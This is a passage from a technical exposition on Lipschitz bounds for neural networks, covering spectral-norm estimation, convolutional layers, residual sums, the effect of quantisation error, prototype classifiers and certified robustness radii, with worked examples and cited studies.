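Apart from the rescaling, each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The part along the most stretched direction grows fastest and eventually dominates. For W₁, the squared ratio of the second singular value to the first is about 0.32, so each round shrinks the part along the second direction to about a third of its previous size relative to the first. If the two singular values differed by only 1%, the second part would still have about 13% of its original relative size after 100 rounds.

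Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, because its estimate is the factor by which W stretches one particular vector, and the spectral norm is the largest such factor. Stopping early therefore gives an underestimate, and a guarantee built on it may be false. Developers often recompute the norms at every training step, and *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) notes that some methods run only one round each time. Starting from the vector saved at the previous training step helps, since the weights have changed little, but storing these vectors takes memory.

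Delattre and colleagues propose Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest one. The method replaces W by its Gram matrix WᵀW, the transpose of W times W, which squares every singular value, and then does the same to the result. After t such steps, taking the 2^t-th root of the Frobenius norm gives

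(σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p), with p = 2^(t+1),

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of W. This is the ℓp norm of the list of singular values. It is at least σ₁ for every p and approaches σ₁ as p grows. The table compares the two methods on W₁, whose spectral norm is 2.3028, with power iteration starting from (1, 0).

| Steps completed | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.414 | 2.646 |
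| 1 | 1.844 | 2.360 |
| 2 | 2.221 | 2.306 |
| 3 | 2.294 | 2.303 |

In a numerical comparison by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of the computer's precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. The repeated squaring in Gram iteration soon produces numbers too large for the computer to store, so the algorithm rescales the matrix at each step. It undoes the rescaling at the end so that the result is still an upper bound.

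Gram iteration must multiply whole matrices, while power iteration only multiplies a matrix by a vector. Scaman and Virmaux show that power iteration doesn't need the matrix written out. For a layer f(x) = Wx + b, the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖² is WᵀWx, which is what each round computes before rescaling. Any automatic differentiation library can therefore run power iteration on a layer by evaluating the layer as a function.

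### Convolutions as large matrices

Convolutional layers are linear, but the matrices that represent them are very large. A convolution slides a small array of weights, the kernel, over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Each row of the matrix contains the same few weights, shifted to a different position, and zeros elsewhere. An image with 32 by 32 positions and 64 channels (numbers at each position) has 65,536 coordinates. A convolution that preserves this size has a matrix with more than four billion entries, even though a 3 by 3 kernel contains only 36,864 weights.

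One early shortcut was to rearrange the kernel into a small matrix and compute that matrix's norm. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, point out that this norm often differs considerably from the norm of the convolution. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, −1) subtracts each value's right-hand neighbour from it. Written as a one-row matrix, this kernel has norm √2, or about 1.41. But if the signal wraps around at its ends, the convolution sends (1, −1, 1, −1) to (2, −2, 2, −2), which is twice as long, so its norm is at least 2. The norms differ because the kernel's windows overlap, so each value of the signal contributes to two outputs.

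Sedghi and colleagues found an exact method for computing the spectral norm of convolutions that wrap around at the edges. Such a convolution turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency, changing only its height and position. Waves of different frequencies are perpendicular as vectors, so the convolution treats each frequency separately. With a single channel, its stretch factors are the absolute values of the kernel's Fourier coefficients, and the largest is the spectral norm. The kernel (1, −1) stretches a wave of frequency ω (in radians per position) by 2|sin(ω/2)|, which reaches 2 for the alternating signal above.

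With m input and m output channels, each frequency has an m by m matrix that mixes the channels. The spectral norm of the layer is the largest spectral norm among these small matrices. In the example with 32 by 32 positions, this replaces one matrix of 65,536 rows with 1,024 matrices of 64 rows and cuts the number of operations by a factor of roughly a million. Delattre and colleagues apply Gram iteration to the small matrices, which is faster than finding all their singular values and still gives an upper bound.

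Most image networks surround the image with zeros instead of wrapping around, which changes the matrix and its norm. For the kernel (1, −1) on a signal of three values, the wrap-around norm is √3, or about 1.73, but the norm with a zero after the last value is about 1.80. The wrap-around calculation at the same size can therefore underestimate the norm. Runkel, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization*, avoid this by calculating the wrap-around norm for the slightly larger, padded signal. The matrix of the zero-padded convolution is part of that larger matrix, and removing rows or columns cannot increase a spectral norm. In the example, one extra position gives a valid bound of 2.

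The norm of a zero-padded convolution also depends on the image size, so a norm calculated for small images may be too low for larger ones. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) derives a bound that holds for any image size and any kind of padding. It treats the kernel as a four-dimensional array, computes an analogue of the spectral norm for that array, and multiplies it by the square root of the number of positions in the kernel. For the kernel (1, −1), this gives √2 × √2 = 2. In *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024) instead adapt Gram iteration to zero padding. They convolve the kernel with itself at each step, which is equivalent to squaring the large matrix but avoids constructing it.

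Some architectures make the calculation much faster. Runkel and colleagues study networks that filter each channel on its own and mix the channels in a separate step. Calculating the norm of the filtering step then requires only the largest Fourier coefficient of each channel's kernel, and the mixing step requires only the norm of one small matrix. When they trained MobileNetV2, an image classifier of this type, controlling all the norms added only 2% to the training time.

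### When the product bound is exact

For a single linear layer, the bound is exact, because the layer stretches some input direction by exactly the spectral norm. Adding ReLU leaves it exact if some input makes every neuron positive, since ReLU changes nothing near that input. Otherwise the bound may be too large. For example, a layer that sends one number t to the pair ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) has a weight matrix of norm √2, but at most one of its neurons is active at a time, so its true constant is 1.

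A network with several layers reaches the product of its layers' constants only if the layers' worst cases also line up. According to Scaman and Virmaux, in the ℓ2 norm this means that the direction in which one matrix's output is longest must, after the activation, match the direction that the next matrix stretches most. ReLU can only keep or delete coordinates, so it must also delete none of the movement in that first direction.

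Suppose a network has two diagonal layers with ReLU between them. The first multiplies the two coordinates by 3 and 1, and the second multiplies them by 2 and 1. For positive inputs, a change of 0.1 in the first coordinate changes the output by 0.6, so the product bound of 6 is exact. If the second layer multiplies them by 1 and 2 instead, the product bound is still 6, but the two layers together stretch the coordinates by 3 and 2, so the true constant is 3.

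In the two-neuron classifier, the output of W₁ is longest in the direction (0.957, 0.290), while W₂ stretches (0.707, −0.707) most. These directions are about 62 degrees apart, and deleting either coordinate of the first would shorten it, so the true ℓ2 constant must be below 4.606. The ℓ∞ bound of 6 is also too high. Reaching it would require both hidden neurons to move by three times the size of the perturbation, in opposite directions. The first neuron moves that far only when both inputs change by the full amount in the same direction, but then their effects on the second neuron cancel. Scaman and Virmaux expect such misalignment in trained networks too, since nothing in ordinary training makes the most stretched directions of neighbouring layers align.

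## Adding bounds with the triangle inequality

Multiplying Lipschitz constants gives a bound for layers that follow one another. Many networks also add the outputs of different layers, and developers often run a slightly altered copy of the network they analysed. The triangle inequality gives bounds in both cases.

### Skip connections and other sums

Suppose f and g take the same input and have Lipschitz constants L_f and L_g. Then

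‖f(x) + g(x) − f(y) − g(y)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ (L_f + L_g) ‖x − y‖,

so the constant of f + g is at most L_f + L_g. A skip connection turns a block g(x) into x + g(x). The identity map has constant 1, so if g has constant L, the new block has constant at most 1 + L.

Residual networks chain many such blocks together. With twelve blocks and L = 1, each block has a bound of 2 and the chain has a bound of 2¹² = 4,096. Multiplying every branch g by 1/12 lowers each block's bound to 1 + 1/12 and the chain's bound to about 2.61. With N blocks and branches scaled by 1/N, the chain's bound is (1 + 1/N)^N, which stays below e, about 2.72, however many blocks there are. For branches with constant L, the limit is e^L. With L = 3 that is about 20, while twelve unscaled blocks have a bound of 4¹², or almost 17 million. Training can still loosen the bound by enlarging the weights inside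 the branches, which raises L.

The reverse triangle inequality adds a lower bound. If g has Lipschitz constant L, the outputs of the block x + g(x) at two inputs are at least (1 − L) times as far apart as the inputs. With L = 0.5, the block multiplies every distance by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, so two different inputs never produce the same output.

Some networks concatenate the outputs of two branches instead of adding them. In the ℓ2 norm, the squared distances add, so the bound is √(L_f² + L_g²). Luo and colleagues prove the corresponding rule for every ℓp norm with finite p. Branches with constants 3 and 4 give an ℓ2 bound of 5 when concatenated and 7 when added.

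Luo and colleagues also extend the sum rule to any feed-forward network whose graph has no loops. Each node applies its function to every incoming signal and adds the results. To find the bound, they assign the number 1 to the input node. Working towards the output, they then assign each node the sum of the numbers of the nodes that feed it, multiplied by the node's own Lipschitz constant. By the sum and composition rules, each number is a Lipschitz bound for the map from the input to that node's output.

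For example, suppose three nodes with constants 0.5, 1 and 2 read the input and feed a fourth node with constant 2. The bound at the fourth node is 2 × (0.5 + 1 + 2) = 7. If an output node with constant 1 receives both this signal and the input, the bound for the network is 7 + 1 = 8. Multiplying out the brackets gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 1, with one term for each of the four routes from input to output. In general, the bound is the sum over all routes of the product of the constants along each route.

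The number of routes can grow exponentially with depth. In a network with twelve residual blocks, a signal can take either the branch or the skip connection at each block, which makes 4,096 routes, and with L = 1 each route adds 1 to the bound. The sum treats all routes as if they moved the output in the same direction, so it can be far too large. Suppose ten parallel branches each copy a different one of the input's ten coordinates and set the rest to zero. Each branch has constant 1, so the sum over routes is 10, but the branches added together reproduce the input, so the true constant is 1.

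Luo and colleagues recommend cutting the graph wherever all routes pass through a single node and multiplying the bounds of the pieces, which they say gives a significantly tighter bound. The result is tighter only if at least one piece has a better bound than the sum over its routes. If the bound for each piece is that sum, multiplying them gives the same number as before, just as 2¹² equals 4,096. Cutting does let an analyst replace the 10 for the parallel branches above with 1 and keep the rest of the calculation.

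### Comparing a network with an altered copy

Quantisation rounds a network's weights to fewer bits, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Both make the network cheaper to run, but a guarantee for the original network f does not automatically carry over to the altered network f̃. To find how far f̃(x + δ) can lie from f(x), we can go by way of a third point, f(x + δ):

‖f̃(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖f̃(x + δ) − f(x + δ)‖ + ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖.

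The last term, the effect of the perturbation on the original network, is at most Lε. The term before it is the effect of the alteration when both networks receive the same input.

We can bound the effect of the alteration one layer at a time. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) does this with a series of hybrid networks. Hybrid k uses the altered versions of layers 1 to k and the original versions of the rest, so hybrid 0 is f and the last hybrid is f̃. The differences between consecutive hybrids add up to f̃ − f, because the intermediate terms cancel in a telescoping sum.

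Hybrids k − 1 and k are identical up to layer k, so layer k receives the same input in both. Suppose that altering this layer changes its output by at most e_k. The remaining layers are the original ones in both hybrids, and they multiply the difference by at most the product of their constants. With K layers, the triangle inequality gives

‖f̃(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ e₁L₂L₃⋯L_K + e₂L₃⋯L_K + … + e_K.

Take three layers with constants 2, 3 and 0.5, and an error of at most 0.01 in each.

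| Layer | Constant | Error | Product of later constants | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 |

The alteration moves the output by at most 0.03. An input perturbation of size 0.1 passes through all three layers and adds at most 2 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, for a total of at most 0.33. The first layer's constant of 2 multiplies only the input perturbation, because the alteration introduces no error before that layer.

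Large constants make these errors accumulate quickly. In a network with ten layers and an error of 0.01 in each, the total error is at most 0.1 if every constant is 1 and at most 10.23 if every constant is 2. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that how sensitive a network is to the weights of its early layers depends on how sensitive its later layers are to their inputs. The same reasoning therefore applies to changes in the weights during training and to noise that developers add to protect private data.

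The errors e_k come from rounding the weights. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, storing them in 8 bits puts them on a grid with spacing 1/127, and rounding moves each weight by at most about 0.004. With 4 bits the spacing is 1/7 and the limit is about 0.071. The layer's output changes by at most ‖ΔW‖‖z‖, where ΔW is the change in the weight matrix and z is the layer's input. For a layer with 100 inputs between −1 and 1, moving each weight by 0.004 can change an output by 0.4. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) proves an ℓ∞ bound of this kind for activations that have Lipschitz constant 1 and map zero to zero. Such activations cannot make a vector longer, which helps to limit the size of z in later layers.

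*When Bits Break Recourse* uses the sum to explain why some layers need more bits than others. The paper studies models that make decisions such as whether a person gets credit, and the advice that tells a rejected applicant what to change. Quantisation can make this advice fail even if the model's overall accuracy stays the same. In the three-layer example, an extra bit for the first layer would roughly halve the largest contribution. In practice, however, the paper measures the total error by sampling inputs near the recommended change, and it notes that the largest error in a sample is only a lower bound.

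The choice of intermediate point affects the size of the bound. In *Divide and Conquer*, Elthakeb, Pilligundla and colleagues (2019) divided a network into sections, trained a quantised version of each section separately and joined them up again. To check that errors would not build up, they derived the same sum over layers, Δ, but their bound on the distance between the two networks' outputs is 3Δ, three times the one above.

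The extra factor comes from the choice of intermediate term in the triangle inequality. For two layers, Elthakeb and colleagues use the quantised second layer applied to the original first layer's output, so they must compare the quantised second layer's outputs at two different inputs. Rounding can make these outputs jump, so the bound on their difference includes an extra 2e₂, one rounding error for each input. Using the original second layer applied to the quantised first layer's output avoids this. The original layer has a Lipschitz constant, so the two differences are at most e₂ and L₂e₁, which add up to Δ.

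Elthakeb and colleagues' rule for how large a perturbation is safe can be loosened in a similar way. If the output may move by at most r, they allow perturbations up to (r − 5Δ)/L, where L is the product of the original layers' constants. Splitting the distance at f(x + δ), as above, allows perturbations up to (r − Δ)/L. With r = 0.5, Δ = 0.03 and L = 3, the limit rises from 0.117 to 0.157. Neither limit is guaranteed to be safe if L is estimated from data, and they estimated each layer's constant from the largest ratio they observed.

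Some researchers start from a permitted total error and divide it among the layers. *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets* (2026) studies whether a large random network contains a smaller one that imitates a given target network, so that pruning could replace training. For a target with ℓ layers and a permitted error of ε, the proof uses a pruned replacement for each layer with an error of at most ε/(2ℓ) on inputs of length up to 1. These layer errors add up to at most ε/2, which leaves room for the extra error that arises because the pruned network's intermediate vectors can be slightly longer than 1. With ε = 0.1 and five layers, each layer may contribute 0.01, and the total error is at most 1.01⁵ − 1, or about 0.051.

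Pruning also affects the altered network's own Lipschitz bound. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), which studies networks that choose actions in reinforcement learning, proves that removing weights never increases a bound based on certain matrix norms. One such norm is the largest row sum of absolute values, since replacing a weight with zero cannot increase any row's sum. The spectral norm is not one of them. For example, replacing the −1 with 0 in the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) raises its spectral norm from 1.414 to 1.618. The title's claim therefore applies to a bound, which the paper notes can be loose compared with the network's true sensitivity.

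Bounds on the difference between two networks can also be loose. *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (2020) tested its method on 100 random networks with four hidden layers and a single input, rounding all numbers to multiples of 0.25. The bounds held for all inputs but became looser as the number of neurons grew.

### Distances to reference points

For any fixed point w, the reverse triangle inequality gives

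|‖u − w‖ − ‖v − w‖| ≤ ‖u − v‖,

so the distance to w is a function with Lipschitz constant 1. This leads to a guarantee for classifiers that compare an input with stored examples. A nearest-prototype classifier keeps one or more representative points, called prototypes, for each class and chooses the class of the closest one. For images, it usually measures distances between embeddings, lists of numbers that a network h computes so that similar images end up close together.

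If h has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of size ε changes the distance to each prototype by at most Lε. Let d₁ be the distance to the closest prototype and d₂ the distance to the closest prototype of any other class. After the perturbation, the first distance is at most d₁ + Lε and the second is at least d₂ − Lε. The prediction cannot change as long as

2Lε < d₂ − d₁.

If the distances are 3 and 7 and L = 2, the smaller distance stays smaller for every perturbation of size less than 1. At size 1, both distances could be 5.

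Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, use this argument but warn against making L as small as possible, because shrinking L also brings the embeddings closer together and so reduces the gap d₂ − d₁. Their training method penalises the network when a random neighbour of a training image lands too far from it in the embedding. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, their classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under an attack of size 0.20, while networks trained without the penalty kept almost none. Khan and colleagues call this robustness empirical rather than certified, because checking random neighbours cannot prove a value of L.

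Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022) obtain a provable L for image search in *RetrievalGuard*. Their system finds the stored image closest to a query, and a search succeeds if the two images belong to the same class. The gap is now the distance from the query to the nearest image of another class minus the distance to the nearest image of the right class. If a perturbation is smaller than the gap divided by 2L, the closest image still has the right class, though it may be a different image.

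To limit L, Wu and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the query many times and average the resulting embeddings. If no embedding is longer than F and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged embedding has a Lipschitz constant of at most (F/σ)√(2/π). With F = 1 and σ = 1 this is about 0.80, so a gap of 0.5 guarantees that perturbations up to about 0.31 won't change the result. More noise gives a smaller constant, but it obscures the image and makes more searches fail.

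No computer can calculate the average exactly, so the system estimates it from 100,000 noisy copies, which takes about three minutes per image. The gap is the difference between two distances, each measured between two estimated embeddings. Wu and colleagues therefore use the triangle inequality to account for the sampling errors, subtracting four of them from the measured gap. The resulting guarantee holds with 99% probability. In about 4% of successful searches, the gap was too small to stay positive after this subtraction, compared with 14% when the system used 10,000 copies. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) applies the same kind of averaging to classifiers that represent each class by a prototype computed from a handful of examples.

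Half the gap is often a pessimistic estimate of how far an embedding can move safely. In Euclidean space, the boundary between two prototypes is the plane halfway between them. If the prototypes are a distance D apart, the embedding's distance to this plane is

(d₂² − d₁²) / (2D).

Suppose an embedding is at Euclidean distances d₁ < d₂ from two prototypes that are D apart. Its distance to the decision boundary between them is (d₂² − d₁²)/(2D). By the triangle inequality, D is at most d₁ + d₂, so the distance to the boundary is at least (d₂ − d₁)/2, with equality only if the embedding lies on the line segment between the prototypes. For d₁ = 3 and d₂ = 7, the lower bound is 2. The exact distance is also 2 if the prototypes are 10 apart, but it is 4 if they are 5 apart, which doubles the input perturbation guaranteed to be safe.

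In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) use this sharper formula to certify a measure of how similar two images look to people. Each test example has a reference image, two altered versions and a human judgement of which version is closer to the reference. DreamSim, the leading measure at the time, matched the human judgement on 96.2% of examples. When Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked the reference image with ℓ2 perturbations of size 2, agreement fell to 0.9%.

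LipSim replaces DreamSim's network with one whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 and scales every embedding to length 1. Scaling up a short vector could stretch distances, so the system gives no answer if an embedding is shorter than 1 before scaling. No embedding in the test data was that short. One version, trained to imitate DreamSim, matched human judgments on 82.9% of the unperturbed examples. The table shows the share of examples on which it matched them and no perturbation of the reference image up to the given size could change its answer.

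| Size of perturbation (ℓ2) | Certified agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 66.4% |
| 0.28 | 44.9% |
| 0.42 | 23.5% |

These certificates cover much smaller perturbations than the attacks needed to succeed. One version of LipSim agreed with people on 85.6% of the unperturbed examples and 82.9% under attacks of size 0.5, but its certificates covered only 11.2% at size 0.42. Weak attacks and loose bounds may each explain part of the difference.

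The argument about prototypes requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, which many similarity measures do not. DreamSim and LipSim use one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the distance from first to last is 1, but the two steps through the middle vector add up to only 0.59. Ghazanfari and colleagues avoid this problem by working with the embeddings themselves, whose Euclidean distances satisfy the inequality. They note that an earlier method, which relied on an approximate triangle inequality for such measures, gave very loose bounds.

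*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) avoids the need for L by also measuring the perturbation in the embedding. It uses LPIPS, a perceptual distance that equals the Euclidean distance between embeddings from an image network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, its classifier was correct on 80.3% of the images and provably robust on 40.5%. An adversarially trained network was correct on only 9.8% under attack in the same setting. The guarantee covers all images within a certain LPIPS distance of the original, but working out how large a change to the pixels is safe would require a Lipschitz bound for the embedding.

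### Covering a region with tested points

A Lipschitz bound also extends the result of a single test to nearby inputs. If we know f(p) at a tested point p and L is a Lipschitz bound, then f(x) lies within Lr of f(p) for every x within distance r of p. If every point of a region is within r of some tested point, the tests limit the output over the whole region. The tested points are then called a cover of the region, and the smallest number of points that can form a cover is the covering number, which Xu and Mannor used to study generalisation.

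*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) uses a cover with only one point to create test problems for verification software. Its network has Lipschitz constant 1 in the ℓ2 norm and k inputs, each between −1.6 and −1.4. The centre of this box is at most 0.1√k from any point in it, so the output anywhere in the box is within 0.1√k of the output at the centre. This gives ±0.2 for four inputs and ±1 for a hundred. To create false statements that the software should reject, the benchmark's developers ran the network on 10 million random inputs, since the largest output they found is a lower limit on the true maximum.

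Narrowing the range requires testing more points. Suppose all n inputs lie between 0 and 1, L = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, and we want to know the output everywhere to within 0.1. Each tested point covers a cube with sides of 0.2. Five such cubes fit along each axis, so a grid of 5ⁿ points is enough. No arrangement can use fewer, because each cube has a volume of 0.2ⁿ and together they must cover a volume of 1. Halving the permitted error, or doubling L, multiplies the number of points by 2ⁿ.

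| Number of inputs | Points for an error of 0.1 | Points for an error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,000 |
| 10 | about 9.8 million | 10 billion |
| 784 | about 10⁵⁴⁸ | 10⁷⁸⁴ |

Covering is therefore practical for a controller with three sensors but not for a 28 by 28 pixel image. In the ℓ2 norm a grid needs even more points, because the corners of a cube with side s are s√n/2 from its centre.

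The same growth weakens Xu and Mannor's bound on the gap between training error and error on new data. They divide the space of possible examples into K cells within which the loss varies little. If the loss never exceeds 1, their bound for m training examples includes a term of about √(2K ln 2/m). Reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 139 training examples per cell, which is impossible if K is anywhere near 5⁷⁸⁴.

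Even the neighbourhood of one image takes too many points to cover. The ℓ∞ perturbations of size up to 0.1 form a cube with sides of 0.2 around the image, and covering it with cubes half as wide, each centred on a tested point, takes 2⁷⁸⁴ points, or about 10²³⁶. Certificates for images therefore usually rely on a single tested point, the image itself, and on keeping L as small as possible.

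## From an output bound to a guaranteed prediction

A Lipschitz bound limits how far a classifier's scores can move, but users mostly act on the predicted class. That class changes only if another score overtakes the highest one. The gap between the highest score and the runner-up is the margin. Dividing the margin by a suitable multiple of the Lipschitz bound gives a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation to the input can change the predicted class.

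### Where the √2 comes from

Let M be the margin at an input and L a Lipschitz bound for the scores in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation of length ε moves the vector of scores by at most Lε. Suppose it lowers the top score by a and raises a rival's score by b, so that the gap between them shrinks by a + b. Both changes are coordinates of the same movement, so √(a² + b²) is at most Lε. Under this limit, a + b is largest when the two are equal, at Lε/√2 each, and their sum is then √2 Lε. The rival need not be the original runner-up, but every other class starts at least M behind. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

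ε < M / (√2 L).

For M = 3 and L = 1, the certified radius is about 2.12. If we let each score move by the full Lε independently, we would get only M/(2L) = 1.5. That is too pessimistic in the ℓ2 norm, because if one score moves by the full Lε, the other can't move at all.

Brau and colleagues state the result for every ℓp norm. The factor √2 becomes 2^(1 − 1/p), and L must be a bound in the same norm. In ℓ∞ the factor is 2, since all scores can move by Lε at once. In ℓ1 it is 1, since the movements of the scores add up to at most Lε.

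### A separate constant for each pair of classes

We can also bound the score differences directly. If the network predicts class c, class j stays behind as long as f_c − f_j is positive. This difference is a function with a single output and has a Lipschitz constant of its own, L_cj, so a perturbation of length ε lowers it by at most L_cj ε. The certified radius is then the smallest value of

(f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / L_cj

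over all the other classes j. The smallest ratio need not belong to the runner-up. If the scores are 5, 3 and 2, and the constants are 1 for the second class and 6 for the third, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, so the third class sets the radius.

This radius is never smaller than M/(√2 L), because every gap is at least M and, by the argument about a and b, L_cj is at most √2 L for every pair. The radius can be much larger than that when the scores rise and fall together. For example, a network with a single input t might have scores 5t + 1 and 4t. Their difference is t + 1, which has constant 1, so the radius at t = 0 is 1. The scores tie at t = −1, so no larger radius would be valid. The vector of both scores has constant √41, or about 6.40, so M/(√2 L) gives a radius of only 0.11.

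To adapt the product bound to a pair of classes, we replace the norm of the final weight matrix by ‖w_c − w_j‖, where w_c and w_j are the matrix's rows for the two classes, and keep the constants of the earlier layers. The bound for each pair is no looser than before, because ‖w_c − w_j‖ is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the final matrix.

### From one hidden layer to deep ReLU networks

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave the first guarantees of this kind for individual inputs in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They integrated the slope of the score difference along the straight segment from x to x + δ. For the prediction to change, this integral must cancel the gap between the scores, which puts a lower limit on the length of δ. For linear classifiers, this limit equals the distance to the decision boundary.

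Hein and Andriushchenko used local constants because they expected a good classifier to be almost flat inside each class and steep only at the transitions. A global constant reflects the steepest transition anywhere, even for an input far from it. A local constant covers only a ball of radius R around the input, so the guarantee cannot extend beyond R. Suppose the gap is 1 and the local constant is 1 on a ball of radius 0.5, 1.25 on a ball of radius 0.8, and 4 on a ball of radius 2. The ratios of gap to constant are 1, 0.8 and 0.25. The certified radius is the smaller of this ratio and R, which gives 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The theorem allows any R, so an analyst can choose the one that gives the largest certified radius.

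In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than bounds from global constants. But the researchers had formulas only for networks with one hidden layer and for kernel methods, an older family of classifiers. In deeper networks, their technique has to treat almost every path from input to output separately.

Their proof also required continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, gave a shorter proof that needs only the Lipschitz condition. If g is the score difference and L is its Lipschitz constant, then g(x + δ) is at least g(x) − L‖δ‖, which stays positive until ‖δ‖ reaches g(x)/L. On a graph, g must stay inside a double cone with its tip at the current value and sides of slope ±L. The lower side reaches zero at the certified radius. Weng and colleagues showed that the argument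 also applies to ReLU networks if the largest directional slope replaces the largest gradient.

Neither paper offered a practical way to prove a value of L for a deep network. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) returned to global bounds, calculated layer by layer for convolutions, pooling, skip connections and normalisation with fixed statistics. They proved both the formula with √2 and the version with row differences. Once L is known, certifying a prediction takes no more computation than running the network on the input. They applied the method to a 16-layer residual network, which they believed was the largest network certified at that time.

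### The two-neuron classifier

The classifier from the section on multiplying constants has scores W₂ ReLU(W₁x), where W₁ has rows (1, 2) and (−1, 1), and W₂ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). At x = (1, 0.5), the hidden neurons receive 2 and −0.5, and ReLU turns these into 2 and 0. The scores are then 2 and −2, so the margin is 4. The product bound of 4.606 gives a certified radius of 4/(√2 × 4.606), or about 0.614.

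Using a Lipschitz constant for the pair of scores gives the same result here. The two rows of W₂ differ by (2, −2), which has length 2.828, and multiplying that by the norm of W₁ gives 6.51, which equals √2 × 4.606. The two scores of this network are always negatives of each other, so they move by equal amounts in opposite directions, which is the case where the factor √2 is exact.

The network is small enough that we can compute the exact Lipschitz constant of the score difference. Each of its two ReLU neurons is on or off, so there are four activation patterns, and the score difference is linear within each. Every pattern occurs for some input.

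| Neurons that are on | Score difference | Gradient | Length of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4x₁ + 2x₂ | (4, 2) | 2√5 ≈ 4.47 |
| First only | 2x₁ + 4x₂ | (2, 4) | 2√5 ≈ 4.47 |
| Second only | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | (2, −2) | 2√2 ≈ 2.83 |
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The largest gradient length is 2√5, so the exact constant gives a radius of 4/(2√5), or about 0.894. This is also the true distance to the boundary. Subtracting (0.4, 0.8), a vector of length 0.894, takes the input to (0.6, −0.3), where both neurons are off and both scores are zero. The margin falls at the greatest possible rate along this path. The product bound therefore accounts for the whole shortfall from 0.894 to 0.614, because it puts the constant of the score difference at 6.51 instead of 4.47. A local constant would not give a radius larger than 0.894, since the gradient at x already has length 2√5.

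The boundary is the point where the scores first tie. Just past it, both scores stay at zero, and the second class scores higher only for perturbations longer than 1.118. Software that breaks ties in favour of the first class would keep returning that class up to that length. The margin certificate does not depend on a tie-breaking rule, so its guarantee stops at the first tie.

The calculation should use the scores before any softmax. Softmax preserves their order, so a guarantee for the scores also covers the probabilities, but certifying from the probabilities can give a much smaller radius. In the example, the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018, a margin of 0.964. Softmax halves the Lipschitz bound to 2.303, and the radius falls to 0.296. The factor of 1/2 reflects softmax's slope near a tie, but at these scores softmax is much flatter and has already reduced the margin.

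On an ordinarily trained image classifier, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the layer-by-layer bound was again the main source of the shortfall. They compared the certified radius with the radii that the exact global and local constants would give, and with the smallest perturbation an attack could find. They could only estimate the two exact constants, using the largest gradients they found. By these estimates, the exact global constant would make the radius 39.9 times larger, and the local one would increase it by a further factor of 1.13. The attack distances were 1.82 times larger than the radii from the local constant. The median certified radius was 0.012, about the length of a perturbation that changes nine pixels by one brightness level each, while the median successful attack had length 0.97.

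### Why a large margin proves nothing by itself

Multiplying every score by 100 changes no prediction. It multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by 100, so the certified radius stays the same. A softmax would then give the top class a probability close to 1, even though the same changes to the input would still alter the prediction.

Brau and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph from CIFAR-10 and two networks, an ordinary ResNet-56 (a residual network with 56 layers) and a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by construction. The ResNet's margin at the photograph is 10.2, but it drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24. Since its margin can fall by at most √2 per unit of distance, this corresponds to a margin of about 0.34. The ResNet's margin is about thirty times larger, yet it disappears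 within less than a third of that radius. It falls by an average of about 146 per unit of distance on the way to the boundary, so any valid Lipschitz bound for that score difference must be at least that large.

### A stable prediction can still be wrong

A certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same within a certain distance, whether or not the prediction is correct. If the true class of (1, 0.5) were the second one, the two-neuron classifier would be wrong at every point within 0.614 of that point. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer when the model is in use. A classifier that returns the same class for every input is useless, yet it has an unlimited radius everywhere.

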